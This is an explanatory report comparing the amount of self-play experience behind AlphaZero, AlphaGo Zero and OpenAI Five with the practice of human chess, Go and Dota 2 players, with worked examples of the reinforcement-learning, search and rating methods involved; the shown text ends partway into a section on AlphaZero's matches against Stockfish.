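# How AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned from more play than any human could live through

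## Self-play, simulators and how to count experience

AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are game-playing programs that the research labs DeepMind, in London, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, built between 2017 and 2019. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). OpenAI Five plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaZero and OpenAI Five beat the strongest opponents they met. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank on its game's public ladder, though that is not the same as beating the best professionals. All three practised far more than any human could in a career. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games, and OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of game time.

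These totals could mean that the programs are terrible learners, astonishingly fast ones, or both. Explaining how both can be true requires a few terms.

### Learning a game by playing it

Reinforcement learning means training a system by trial and error, so that actions leading to higher reward become more likely. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose a program keeps a table with a weight for every legal move in every possible position. All the weights start at 4, and the program picks moves at random in proportion to them, so each of the nine squares on the empty board has a 4 in 36 chance, about 11%. The program plays a game against itself in which, say, X opens in the centre and wins. It then adds 2 to the weight of every move X made and subtracts 1 from the weight of every move O made. In the next game, the centre opening has a 6 in 38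 chance, about 16%.

The entire loop is to play, score the result, adjust and repeat. The only outside information is the rules and who won, and a single game reveals little about which moves were good. X may have won despite a poor second move, and the adjustment rewards that move along with the others. O's sound first reply loses weight because O blundered two turns later. These errors average out only because poor moves appear somewhat more often in lost games than in won ones, and it takes many games for the difference to show.

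The large systems probably needed much of their practice because the single result at the end of a game had to serve as feedback on every decision in it. A game of chess usually lasts about 80 moves and a game of Dota 2 about 20,000 decisions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI's engineers reduced the problem by also rewarding intermediate successes, such as kills and gold. When they trained a one-against-one version of the program on wins and losses alone, it learned about ten times more slowly, as OpenAI (2018) reported in the post that introduced OpenAI Five.

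A table can list every position in noughts and crosses, but chess has far too many. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network, a large adjustable formula that gives an answer even for positions that did not come up in training. The network outputs a policy (which moves look good) and a value (who is expected to win). AlphaZero combines these with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising lines of play before each move. OpenAI Five also has a policy and a value, but it does not use look-ahead search.

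### Why the opponent is a copy

In the noughts-and-crosses example, the program learned through self-play by playing both sides. In self-play, a system trains on experience it produces by playing current or past copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term in nearly the same way. But *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs that pair neural networks with tree search, found authors using it more loosely, for single-player problems and sometimes for methods in which no version of the system plays another.

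A learner plays against a copy of itself because the copy is always an even match, and it stays one because it improves whenever the learner does. A learner gets less information from games against a much stronger or weaker opponent. A beginner that plays only grandmasters loses every game, whatever moves it chooses, so the results can't show which of its moves were better. A decent player facing an opponent that moves at random has a similar problem, because it wins almost every game. In information theory, the result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game that one side wins 99 times in 100 carries about 0.08 of a bit on average. By this rough measure, a learner would need some twelve lopsided games to get as much information from the results as from one even game.

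OpenAI called self-play a "natural curriculum", in which no one set the order of the lessons. In OpenAI Five's first games, the characters wandered aimlessly around the map. After several hours of training, they began to collect resources and contest the middle of the map, and after several days they consistently used basic human strategies.

Self-play has a known weakness in games like rock-paper-scissors, where no strategy beats all the others. Zhang and colleagues call a game non-transitive if it contains strategies A, B and C such that A beats B and B beats C, yet A does not beat C. In such a game, a learner that only faces its latest self can cycle indefinitely from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its last opponent each time without improving overall. To guard against this, OpenAI had its program play 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past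 versions. AlphaStar's designers went further and trained it against a league of different agents. AlphaZero played only its latest network against itself, and that was enough to beat the leading chess and shogi programs of the day.

### What the simulator supplies

Self-play needs a simulator, which is software that computes what follows each action. A simulator is exact when it is the game itself or follows the same rules. AlphaZero's was exact. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the program used its perfect knowledge of the rules to work out the position that a sequence of moves leads to, recognise when a game was over, and score the final position as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. None of this requires judgement or can be mistaken. A person learning to negotiate or run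 a company gets feedback that is late and open to argument, whereas AlphaZero got a certain result from every game and could play as many games as its machines could run, each from a fresh board.

An exact simulator can still be slow to run. OpenAI Five trained in the Dota 2 software itself, whose logic runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI noted that one tick of the game takes milliseconds to compute, whereas a chess or Go program needs nanoseconds, so Dota 2 is roughly a million times slower. The program practised in many slightly altered versions of the game as well as the original. The engineers randomised properties such as a character's health, speed and starting level during training, because an early version had beaten other bots but then become confused against people.

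These systems' dependence on simulators affects what anyone can conclude from them. In its April 2019 account of beating the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI acknowledged that experience on this scale can be "impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

### Experience, compute and elapsed time

Experience is the play a learner trains on. Compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, usually measured in petaflop/s-days (a million billion arithmetic operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations) or chip-years (one processor running for a year). Elapsed time is how long training takes by the calendar. A learner is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill, regardless of compute or elapsed time.

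People often confuse these, usually by inferring "it learns quickly" from "it learned in a day". An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose a human student and two programs all reach the same strength.

| Learner | Games played | Processor time per game | Processors | Compute | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human student | 10,000 | – | – | – | 10 years |
| Program A | 10 million | 1 minute | 5,000 | 19 chip-years | 33 hours |
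| Program A, fewer processors | 10 million | 1 minute | 50 | 19 chip-years | 139 days |
| Program B | 1 million | 20 minutes | 5,000 | 38 chip-years | 67 hours |

Program A needs a thousand times as many games as the student, so its sample efficiency is a thousand times worse. But it finishes about 2,600 times sooner, because it runs 5,000 games at once while the student plays one at a time. With most of its processors removed, A would take a hundred times as long, but it would be no worse at learning, because it would still need the same experience and compute. Program B spends longer computing each move and is ten times as sample-efficient as A, but it costs twice as much and finishes later. Someone who pays for processors would choose A, unless games were scarce or expensive because each one involved a real robot or patient, in which case B would be the better choice.

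OpenAI gave real values for all three quantities in one sentence: 45,000 years of self-play, 800 petaflop/s-days and ten months. Each needs qualifying. Berner and colleagues put the compute at 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50, and explain that this covers only adjusting the network, which was roughly 30% of the training run's cost. Running the network to choose moves and running the game each took roughly another 30%, and overheads took the rest. The ten months included only 180 days of training, since the team sometimes restarted the run or went back to an earlier version. OpenAI's stated average of 250 years of play per day holds only for those 180 days, and the average over the whole ten months would be about 150.

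### One game, several counts

Experience has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can change a total by several orders of magnitude. One chess game from AlphaZero's training can be counted as a single game or as about 80 positions. (OpenAI's 2018 post gives the length of a chess game as within 40 moves and the later paper gives 80, presumably because chess players count White's move and Black's reply as one.) Before every move, AlphaZero also ran 800 simulations, each following a line of play forward from the current position, so it examined positions up to 64,000 times during that game, and nearly all of those positions never arose in play.

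Whether those imagined positions count as experience depends on the comparison. They require compute, but a grandmaster calculates variations too, and no one adds the positions she pictured to the number of games she has played. A comparison with human careers should either leave out look-ahead on both sides or estimate it on both sides, and estimating it for people is close to impossible.

Game time is a good unit of experience for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, where the clock is part of the game, but a poor one for chess. In training, AlphaZero spent about 40 milliseconds on each chess move, so a full game took a little over three seconds, while a human tournament game may last hours. Measuring by the clock would therefore make AlphaZero's practice look thousands of times smaller than the same number of human tournament games. For board games, the number of games or positions is a better measure.

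Team games raise a further problem, which is whether to count each match once or once per player. In June 2018 OpenAI Five was playing 180 years of Dota 2 a day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) gave both that figure and 900 years a day, which counts all five bots on a team. The larger number has some justification, because a copy of the same network controls each of the five characters and the training draws on what happens to all of them. The same reasoning would also allow counting both teams, for a total of 1,800 years a day. But a human professional plays one seat per match, so a career total counts each match once. Counting each match once for the program as well keeps the two figures in the same unit, although the program got five views of each match and the professional got one.

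The amount of play a system produces can differ from the amount it trains on, because a program can study the same game more than once. Berner and colleagues tested the effect of reusing data early in training. Using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent at all. They therefore aimed to use each piece about once, so the two amounts are nearly equal for OpenAI Five. The amounts would differ more for a learner that reuses its data heavily, and its sample efficiency should be measured by the play it produced.

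### Ratings and the word "superhuman"

Sample efficiency refers to "a given level of skill", so skill needs a scale as well. The common one is Elo, on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In the usual form, player *a* with rating *R*ₐ has an expected score against player *b* of

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_b − *R*ₐ)/400)),

where a draw counts as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. (The AlphaZero preprint prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would turn that 91% into 73%. It is probably a slip, as the text refers to the standard constant.)

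Only differences between ratings are meaningful on such a scale. A program that has played only copies of itself can gain a thousand points without its rating having any known relation to a human's, so Silver and colleagues included an established program in each set of rating games and fixed its rating to a published value. Elo also assigns each player a single number, so it cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors loop. OpenAI used a different system, TrueSkill, whose ratings cannot be compared with Elo ratings. On OpenAI's scale, a random player is rated 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of the time.

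Superhuman means stronger than the best human players under stated match conditions, and any such claim depends heavily on those conditions. AlphaZero's preprint bases its claim of superhuman chess on 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, at one minute a move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. No human took part, so the claim also relies on the fact that chess programs passed the human world champion in 1997 and kept improving. For chess, that inference is hard to doubt.

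Dota 2 is less clear-cut. OpenAI Five beat the human world champions two games to none, but in a version of the game with 17 playable characters out of 117 and without certain items. Hand-written rules, rather than the trained network, decided the order in which its characters bought equipment. The program also received all the visible information at every step, while a person has to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues doubted that such differences significantly biased the comparison with human players. The Register, writing about an earlier version, called seeing the whole map at once "a pretty big advantage". The match results can't show how much this view helped, because the program had it in every match. They support a claim of superhuman play with those 17 characters, that view and those rules, but are little evidence of how well the program would play with the other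 100 characters.

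## How much experience stands behind a top human player

AlphaZero's tens of millions of games and OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play mean little without a human figure for comparison, and people keep poor records of their own practice. The best records are for chess, where the international federation counts every rated game and psychologists have asked hundreds of players how many hours they practiced. For Go and Dota 2, the figures people cite are guesses by AI researchers.

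### Hours of chess

In 1973 the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours playing or studying the game, and a good club player 1,000 to 5,000. They thought grandmaster strength took about a decade of intense commitment.

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, tested that estimate on 104 Argentinian players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters. For each year they had played chess, the players wrote down how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had spent playing or studying with others. The researchers multiplied each weekly figure by 52 and added up the years. For 34 players, they could also work out the total by the time the player reached a rating of 2200, which is master level. The average was 11,053 hours, near the bottom of Simon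 and Chase's range, and individual totals ran from 3,016 to 23,608 hours. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without reaching that rating.

Masters are rated well below grandmasters, who are usually above 2500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 300 points higher has an expected score of about 85%. The three grandmasters in the Argentinian sample left the questions about hours blank, so the closest available figures are from the international masters, one title below. They averaged 27,929 hours by an average age of 29, but there were at most ten of them and their totals varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 16,000 hours.

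*The role of deliberate practice in chess expertise* (Charness, Tuffiash and colleagues, 2005) found that grandmasters had spent about 5,000 hours studying alone in their first decade of serious chess, or 500 a year. This is close to the rate for the Argentinian international masters, who had studied alone for 10,602 hours over roughly 19 years, or about 560 a year. Solitary study made up 38% of the international masters' total hours. If grandmasters divide their time in the same way, they spend about 13,000 hours on chess in their first serious decade.

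A fair estimate for a grandmaster is 10,000 to 15,000 hours of chess by the time of the title and around 30,000 by the age of thirty, with an outer range of 10,000 to 50,000. Prodigies may fall below that range. Magnus Carlsen, later world champion, recalled that he hardly played until he was eight, and he earned the title at thirteen years and three months. Forty hours of chess a week over those five years would have given him about 11,000 hours, and he probably spent less time than that because he was in school.

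These numbers are uncertain because they depend on adults remembering how they spent their weeks as children, and multiplying by 52 assumes that they practised every week of the year. Econlib (2014) quotes a later analysis in which masters averaged 10,530 hours of practice, but this doesn't independently confirm the Argentinian result because it comes from 16 players in the same sample.

Hours also predict strength only loosely. Burgoyne, Nye and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Domain-Specific Experience on Chess Skill*, reanalysed the data of Charness and colleagues for 377 players with an average peak rating of 2087. Converted from the paper's logarithms, the typical totals up to a player's peak were about 2,600 hours of serious study and 2,800 of tournament play. Practice, instruction and starting age together accounted for 63% of the variation in peak rating. In the Argentinian data,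 the slowest master needed eight times as much practice as the fastest, but this difference is small compared with the gap between people and programs.

### From hours to games and positions

Rated tournament games are the only part of a chess career that is counted as it happens. In *Grandmaster trends 1972-2020*, the psychologist Howard (2020) used the federation's lists to calculate that the median grandmaster had played 512 rated games on receiving the title, with a range of 30 to 2,291. Strength typically levelled off after about 750 to 800 games. In *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, the highest count Howard (2026) reports is 5,316 rated games, played by the Russian grandmaster Igor Naumkin.

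A grandmaster has more experience than 512 games. At the usual pace of about three minutes a move, an 80-move game lasts four hours, so 512 games take some 2,000 hours, perhaps a sixth of what a player has put in by the time they reach that level. The count leaves out club games, training games and, above all, speed chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game.

Gobet and Campitelli also asked about speed chess, and international masters reported playing about 13 games a week. The three grandmasters averaged 122, but the spread of their answers implies that one reported around 300 and the other two about 30 each. At ten minutes a game, 300 games would take 50 hours a week, so that answer is somewhat doubtful. Over twenty years, 30 games a week comes to about 31,000 games, and 13 a week to about 14,000.

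We can also estimate the same quantity from hours. The Argentinian international masters had spent an average of 17,326 hours playing or studying with other people. The split below is invented, but the total and the time per game come from the study.

| Activity | Hours | Time per game | Games | Positions, at 80 a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow games | 8,700 | 4 hours | 2,200 | 0.17 million |
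| Speed games | 4,300 | 10 minutes | 25,800 | 2.06 million |
| Analysis with others | 4,300 | – | – | – |
| Total | 17,300 | | 28,000 | 2.24 million |

Speed games take up a quarter of the time but make up more than nine-tenths of the games. Had the players spent all 17,326 hours on slow games, they would have played about 4,300, compared with about 104,000 if they had played only speed games. The number of games therefore depends more on how fast someone plays than on how long he has been playing, and a range of 10,000 to 100,000 games for a grandmaster is about as narrow as the evidence allows. AlphaZero played a few hundred to a few thousand times as many.

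A player also probably learns more from a game they think about for four hours than from any one of the 24 speed games they could play in that time. Counting only slow games would make people look far more sample-efficient, but it would ignore what they learned from the speed games.

### Go and Dota 2

A Go professional's lifetime experience is most often put at 50,000 games. The figure comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), which argues that human learning differs in kind from what neural networks do. The paper says that Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion who lost 4–1 to DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo in 2016, had "probably" played around that many games in his life, but gives no source or calculation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, repeats the figure "for reference", citing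 Lake and colleagues, beside the hundred million games that AlphaGo has "probably" played against itself. The ratio between these two estimates is 2,000 to 1.

Playing 50,000 games over 25 years means playing 2,000 a year, or five to six every day. At an hour a game, play alone would take 50,000 hours, which is the top of the range for chess masters and leaves no time for study. At twenty minutes a game, it would take about 17,000 hours, which is believable for someone who played quick games throughout childhood. So 50,000 is possible if most of the games were fast. But 20,000 would be just as easy to defend, and a range of 10,000 to 60,000 seems fairer than any single number. Even using 10,000 instead of 50,000 would make the gap only five times larger.

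For Dota 2, the usual figure comes from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and then its chief technology officer. He offered it in 2018 to convey the scale of OpenAI Five's training, which was then running at 180 years of play a day. Clayton, in *OpenAI bots played 180 years of Dota 2 a day*, reports him as saying that if people need up to 20,000 hours to reach professional skill, the program was playing a hundred human lifetimes daily. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* has the lower end of his range, 12,000 hours. In both accounts the hours are an assumption in a comparison, with no measurement behind them. The sum does work out: 180 years is about 1.58 million hours, and a hundredth of that is 15,800. (The "lifetime" here is a player's practice up to turning professional, which is a good deal shorter than a life.)

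A player who puts in forty hours a week would take just under six years to reach 12,000 hours and nearly ten to reach 20,000. Both totals are credible for someone who began as a teenager, and they are similar to the chess totals. If all the hours were spent playing matches of about 45 minutes, the player would have played 16,000 to 27,000 matches. Without breaks, those hours would last 1.4 to 2.3 years. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years is 20,000 to 33,000 times as much.

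| Player | Hours | Games | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess grandmaster | 10,000–50,000 | 10,000–100,000 | Players' recollections, plus federation counts of rated games |
| Go professional | Probably similar to chess | 10,000–60,000 | One unsourced estimate, checked by arithmetic |
| Dota 2 professional | 12,000–20,000 | 16,000–27,000 | An assumption by OpenAI's co-founder |

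### What the totals leave out

Players also learn from many things besides their own games. We can roughly estimate how much experience some of these add by including them in the worked example of the international master with 28,000 games.

The largest item is other people's games. If he had spent all 10,602 hours of his solitary study playing through published games at ten minutes each, he would have seen about 64,000 of them, and his total would rise to 92,000. That would shrink the gap with AlphaZero by a factor of about three. This is an upper limit, since he also spent some of those hours on openings, endings and puzzles. Puzzles add little to the count, since a thousand hours of them at one a minute adds 60,000 positions to more than two million. They may matter more to learning, because someone has picked each position for what it teaches, whereas self-play produces such positions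 only by chance.

The effect of coaching is harder to estimate, but Gobet and Campitelli's data allow an attempt. In their statistical model, a tenfold increase in practice with others was associated with 243 more rating points, and having ever had a coach with 168 more. By that measure, a coach was worth as much as multiplying practice with others by about five. This estimate is generous, because ambitious players are more likely to seek out coaches. Burgoyne and colleagues found only a small effect of instruction, and no sign that it made hours of study more productive. Coaching could therefore be worth at most a fivefold increase in practice, and perhaps very little.

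Counting the positions that people and AlphaZero consider while choosing moves would instead widen the gap. Nobody knows how many positions a person considers, but if it is one every five seconds, a four-hour game would include about 2,900 imagined positions, or 36 for each one on the board. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each position in training. The gap would therefore grow about twentyfold for slow games, and by more for speed games, where people have little time to calculate.

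Players also bring knowledge from outside the game, such as how to read a chess book, follow a plan or guess what an opponent wants, which may explain why they need so little practice. This knowledge has no natural unit, but a player's waking hours put an upper limit on the experience behind it. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has lived through about 117,000 waking hours by the age of twenty, or a little over 13 years of continuous experience. Even if all those hours counted towards a Dota 2 professional's total, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years would still be more than 3,000 times as much.

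No one can convert what a player gains from culture and evolution into hours of play. An opening manual condenses what thousands of players learned by losing, and a child can absorb its advice in an evening. Lake and colleagues argue that even before such teaching, people have "start-up software", capacities that appear in infancy, whether innate or learned early. Infants expect objects to be solid and to keep existing, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can infer what the character is seeking and avoiding, and so which objects are good or bad, before touching the controls.

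How much evolution should count depends on what the comparison is for. A person asking how much practice it takes to get good at chess can leave it out, since no one's ancestors survived by playing chess and grandmasters and beginners share the same inheritance. Evolution does matter when asking whether the brain's way of learning is better than a network's, because the brain starts with what evolution gave it. The programs also started with some help. DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, but *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on the fairness of contests between people and programs, objects that the system could not have taught itself the rules or the idea of tree search, both of which its designers supplied.

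### People and programs on the same unfamiliar games

An experiment can avoid some of this bookkeeping by giving people and programs games that neither has played. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did so with 300 people and 90 simple video games in the style of old Atari games. Each person played six games, so each game had twenty players. The researchers told them which keys worked and left them to discover the rules and the goal. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, with the colours shuffled between players, so nobody could guess that a skull was dangerous or that a key opened a door. The researchers discarded a player's results for any game the player reported having seen before.

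The researchers gave the same games to Double DQN and Rainbow, two reinforcement learning algorithms descended from the first deep learning system to master Atari games. They measured experience by counting the player's own actions. The programs had up to a million actions, while people generally finished a game within 1,000.

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. The median person solved all five levels in under 1,000 actions. Double DQN won the first level as fast as people did, but needed 250,000 actions to complete the first two and never solved the other three. People learned to avoid a deadly object after touching it a handful of times, while Double DQN typically touched it hundreds or thousands of times. Across all 90 games, Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67, more than 1,000 times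 on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22, and Rainbow did no better on average.

The researchers defined efficiency as the share of a game's levels completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per action. A program that gets stuck is therefore penalized both for the levels it missed and for the time it spent. This means that a program rated "1,000 times less efficient" would not necessarily have caught up if given 1,000 times the experience, and on some games it might never have caught up. Neither algorithm was built to learn quickly, as Tsividis and colleagues point out, and both were still pressing keys more or less at random when most people had already finished. The half-way ratio of about 1,000 is close to the chess estimate, but this may be a coincidence, since the ratio describes a beginner's first minutes with a simple game rather than decades spent on a hard one.

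The experiment is better evidence about where the human advantage comes from. Shuffling the colours removed what players might have recognised on sight, but they already knew that games have goals, that objects of one kind behave alike and that some things move because they are chasing something. Tsividis and colleagues built similar assumptions into a program called EMPA. It generates possible rules for the game, plans actions to test them, and then simulates play under the most likely rules to find a way to win. On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA was between one-tenth and ten times as efficient as human players. When the researchers replaced its purposeful exploration with random exploration, it failed badly on many of the games.

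So the right starting knowledge can reduce the experience needed by a factor of something like a thousand, at least in small games. But EMPA had an advantage over people, because it received each scene as a ready-made list of objects and positions and framed its guesses in a subset of the description language used to write the games. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in a world that fits its assumptions less neatly.

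## Millions of games in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

EMPA needed little practice because its designers had built in assumptions about how games work. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, and AlphaZero, a more general version from two months later, started with only the rules and a network full of random numbers. They made up for this by playing millions of games. Their look-ahead search gave them something to learn from every move. They would probably have needed many more games if they had learned only from who won.

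### How search improves the policy

AlphaZero's network turns a board position *s* into a policy and a value:

(**p**, *v*) = *f*_θ(*s*)

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. The policy **p** gives each legal move a probability. The value *v* is the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both are essentially random before training.

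Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. "Monte Carlo" refers to older programs that judged a position by playing more or less random moves to the end of the game, whereas AlphaZero uses the network's value. A simulation starts from the position on the board and follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. The next simulation starts from the same board position, with slightly better averages to guide it.

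The search also needs a rule for choosing which line to follow. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), had AlphaGo Zero choose, at each step, the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ_b *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*Q* is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum under the root is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The first part of the formula favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second part is a bonus for moves with a high probability, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

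Suppose a position has three legal moves, *c* is 1, and the search has run 12 simulations (the probabilities and averages are invented):

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 8 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| B | 30% | 3 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The network gave C a low probability, so the search tried it only once, but that visit led to a promising position. C now has the highest sum, so the next simulation goes there. If the averages stayed the same, the 800 simulations would end with about 82 visits to A, 32 to B and 686 to C. The search would have turned a policy of 60%, 30% and 10% into one of 10%, 4% and 86%.

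In training, AlphaZero kept its games varied by picking each move at random in proportion to these visits and by adding some noise to the probabilities at the start of each search so that no move was ruled out. In matches, it played the move with the most visits.

### What the network learns from a finished game

When a game ended, the program had three things for every position in it: the position itself, the visit percentages from the search (**π**) and the final result (*z*). Training adjusted the network to reduce a quantity called the loss:

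*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in the value. If the network's value was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. One game is a poor guide to how good a position was, but over many similar positions, the value with the smallest total error is the average result.

The second term measures how far the policy is from the search's visit percentages. For each move, it multiplies the percentage by the logarithm of the network's probability, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. In the example above, the original policy gives a loss of 2.08, while one that matched the search exactly would give 0.49, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes the network to output, without searching, the percentages that previously took 800 simulations to find.

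The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's adjustable numbers, multiplied by a small constant (a different *c*, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero). It discourages extreme values that fit the latest games but work badly in new ones.

The second term makes AlphaZero different from the noughts-and-crosses program described earlier, which marked down every move the loser made. AlphaZero's policy learns from the search, so a good move can gain probability even in a lost game. An 80-move game yields 80 sets of visit percentages as well as one result. But these percentages are only as good as the values behind them, which come from game results. At the start of training, the only reliable information in the search came from lines that reached the end of a game, where the rules determined the score.

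Better value estimates make the search more accurate, which gives the policy better targets. The improved policy directs the next search towards better moves, and the loop repeats with stronger games. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the cycling or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect.

### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

AlphaGo Zero used no human games, whereas DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo had begun by learning to predict the moves of human experts. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. The AlphaGo Zero paper describes the program's play at several points during the run, and we can estimate the number of games played by each point if they accumulated evenly.

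| Hours of training | Games played | Standard of play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 million | Greedy captures, much like a human beginner |
| 19 | 1.3 million | The basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| 24 | 1.6 million | Already stronger than a similar network trained on human games |
| 36 | 2.5 million | Rated above the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| 72 | 4.9 million | Beat that version 100–0 |

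After 200,000 games, more than three times the highest estimate for a Go professional's career, AlphaGo Zero still played like a beginner. It also learned ladders only late in training, although these sequences of captures, which can run across the whole board, are one of the first things a human player learns. Perhaps a person sees the repeating pattern and extends it in their head, while the network had to learn from many examples how each arrangement of stones would turn out.

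The 36-hour mark is the best estimate of when AlphaGo Zero passed the top human players, because it then overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. If a professional plays 10,000 to 60,000 games in a career, 2.5 million games is about 40 to 250 careers, far less than the 2,000 to 1 ratio people often quote for Go. The comparison with human players is indirect, since AlphaGo Zero never played Lee and the ratings at this stage came from fast games with 0.4 seconds a move. The 100–0 match at the end of the run is firmer evidence. It used the two-hour time limit from Lee's match, and AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, while its opponent used 48.

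The comparison network learned from human games, so it started out stronger, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But it lost to the self-taught program within a day, after that program had played about 1.6 million games. Roughly that much self-play made up for having no human examples.

In a second run, DeepMind trained a network twice as deep for about 40 days, during which it played 29 million games. It then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master was a version of AlphaGo that had learned partly from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017.

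DeepMind also tested the 40-day network without any search, letting it play whichever move had the highest probability. Its Elo rating was 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. Five seconds of search per move raised the rating by more than 2,000 points, to 5,185. The program could not have searched without an exact simulator, so the simulator mattered as much after training as during it.

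### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero applied almost the same procedure to chess, shogi and Go, training a separate network for each game. DeepMind removed features that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight training examples, because a Go position remains equivalent when the board is rotated or reflected. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction, and AlphaZero did without it in all three games. AlphaZero also estimated the expected result rather than the chance of winning, to allow for draws. It always used its latest network to produce games, whereas AlphaGo Zero had adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games.

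The preprint by Silver and colleagues gives the number of games and the training time for each run, and the training step at which AlphaZero's rating passed that of Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and, in Go, the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Multiplying each run's total games by the share of steps completed gives a rough number of games played by that point. The last row has the figures published a year later.

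| Run | Games | Training time | Time to pass the established program | Games by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 4 hours | 19 million |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Under 2 hours | 4 million |
| Go, 2017 figures | 21 million | 34 hours | 8 hours | 5 million |
| Go, 2018 figures | 140 million | 13 days | 30 hours | 15 million |

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the peer-reviewed version of the preprint, reported the same training times for chess and shogi but 13 days for Go. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, a message to a mailing list for Go programmers, Yamashita (2019) compared the two versions' tables and found that the number of Go games had risen from 21 million to 140 million. He asked whether this was a typo, which seems unlikely because the 13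 days also appear in the main text.

The chip times provide another check on the figures. In both versions, 5,000 TPUs generated the games and each Go move took 200 milliseconds. If each chip ran one search at a time, the 2018 figures imply games of about 200 moves, a normal length for Go, and the 2017 figures imply about 146. The 2018 figures therefore probably describe a real, much longer run, but the reason for the change is unclear.

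The two Go runs produced very different numbers of games, but in each the network trained on 2.9 billion positions, in 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. At 200 moves a game, the longer run's 140 million games contain 28 billion positions, so its network can have trained on at most about a tenth of them. This report measures experience by the amount of play produced, so by that measure the longer run still needed all 140 million games.

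AlphaGo Zero passed the same version of AlphaGo after 2.5 million games, while AlphaZero needed 5 or 15 million. AlphaGo Zero ran twice as many simulations per move and got eight training examples from each position by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero needed some of its extra games because it didn't use this symmetry, which its designers already knew about.

Silver and colleagues reported in the 2018 paper that independent training runs all reached similar strength, so these totals were probably not due to luck.

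### The matches and the argument about Stockfish

In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero played 100 games against each opponent at one minute a move. It beat Stockfish 64–36, with 28 wins, 25 of them as White. It beat Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

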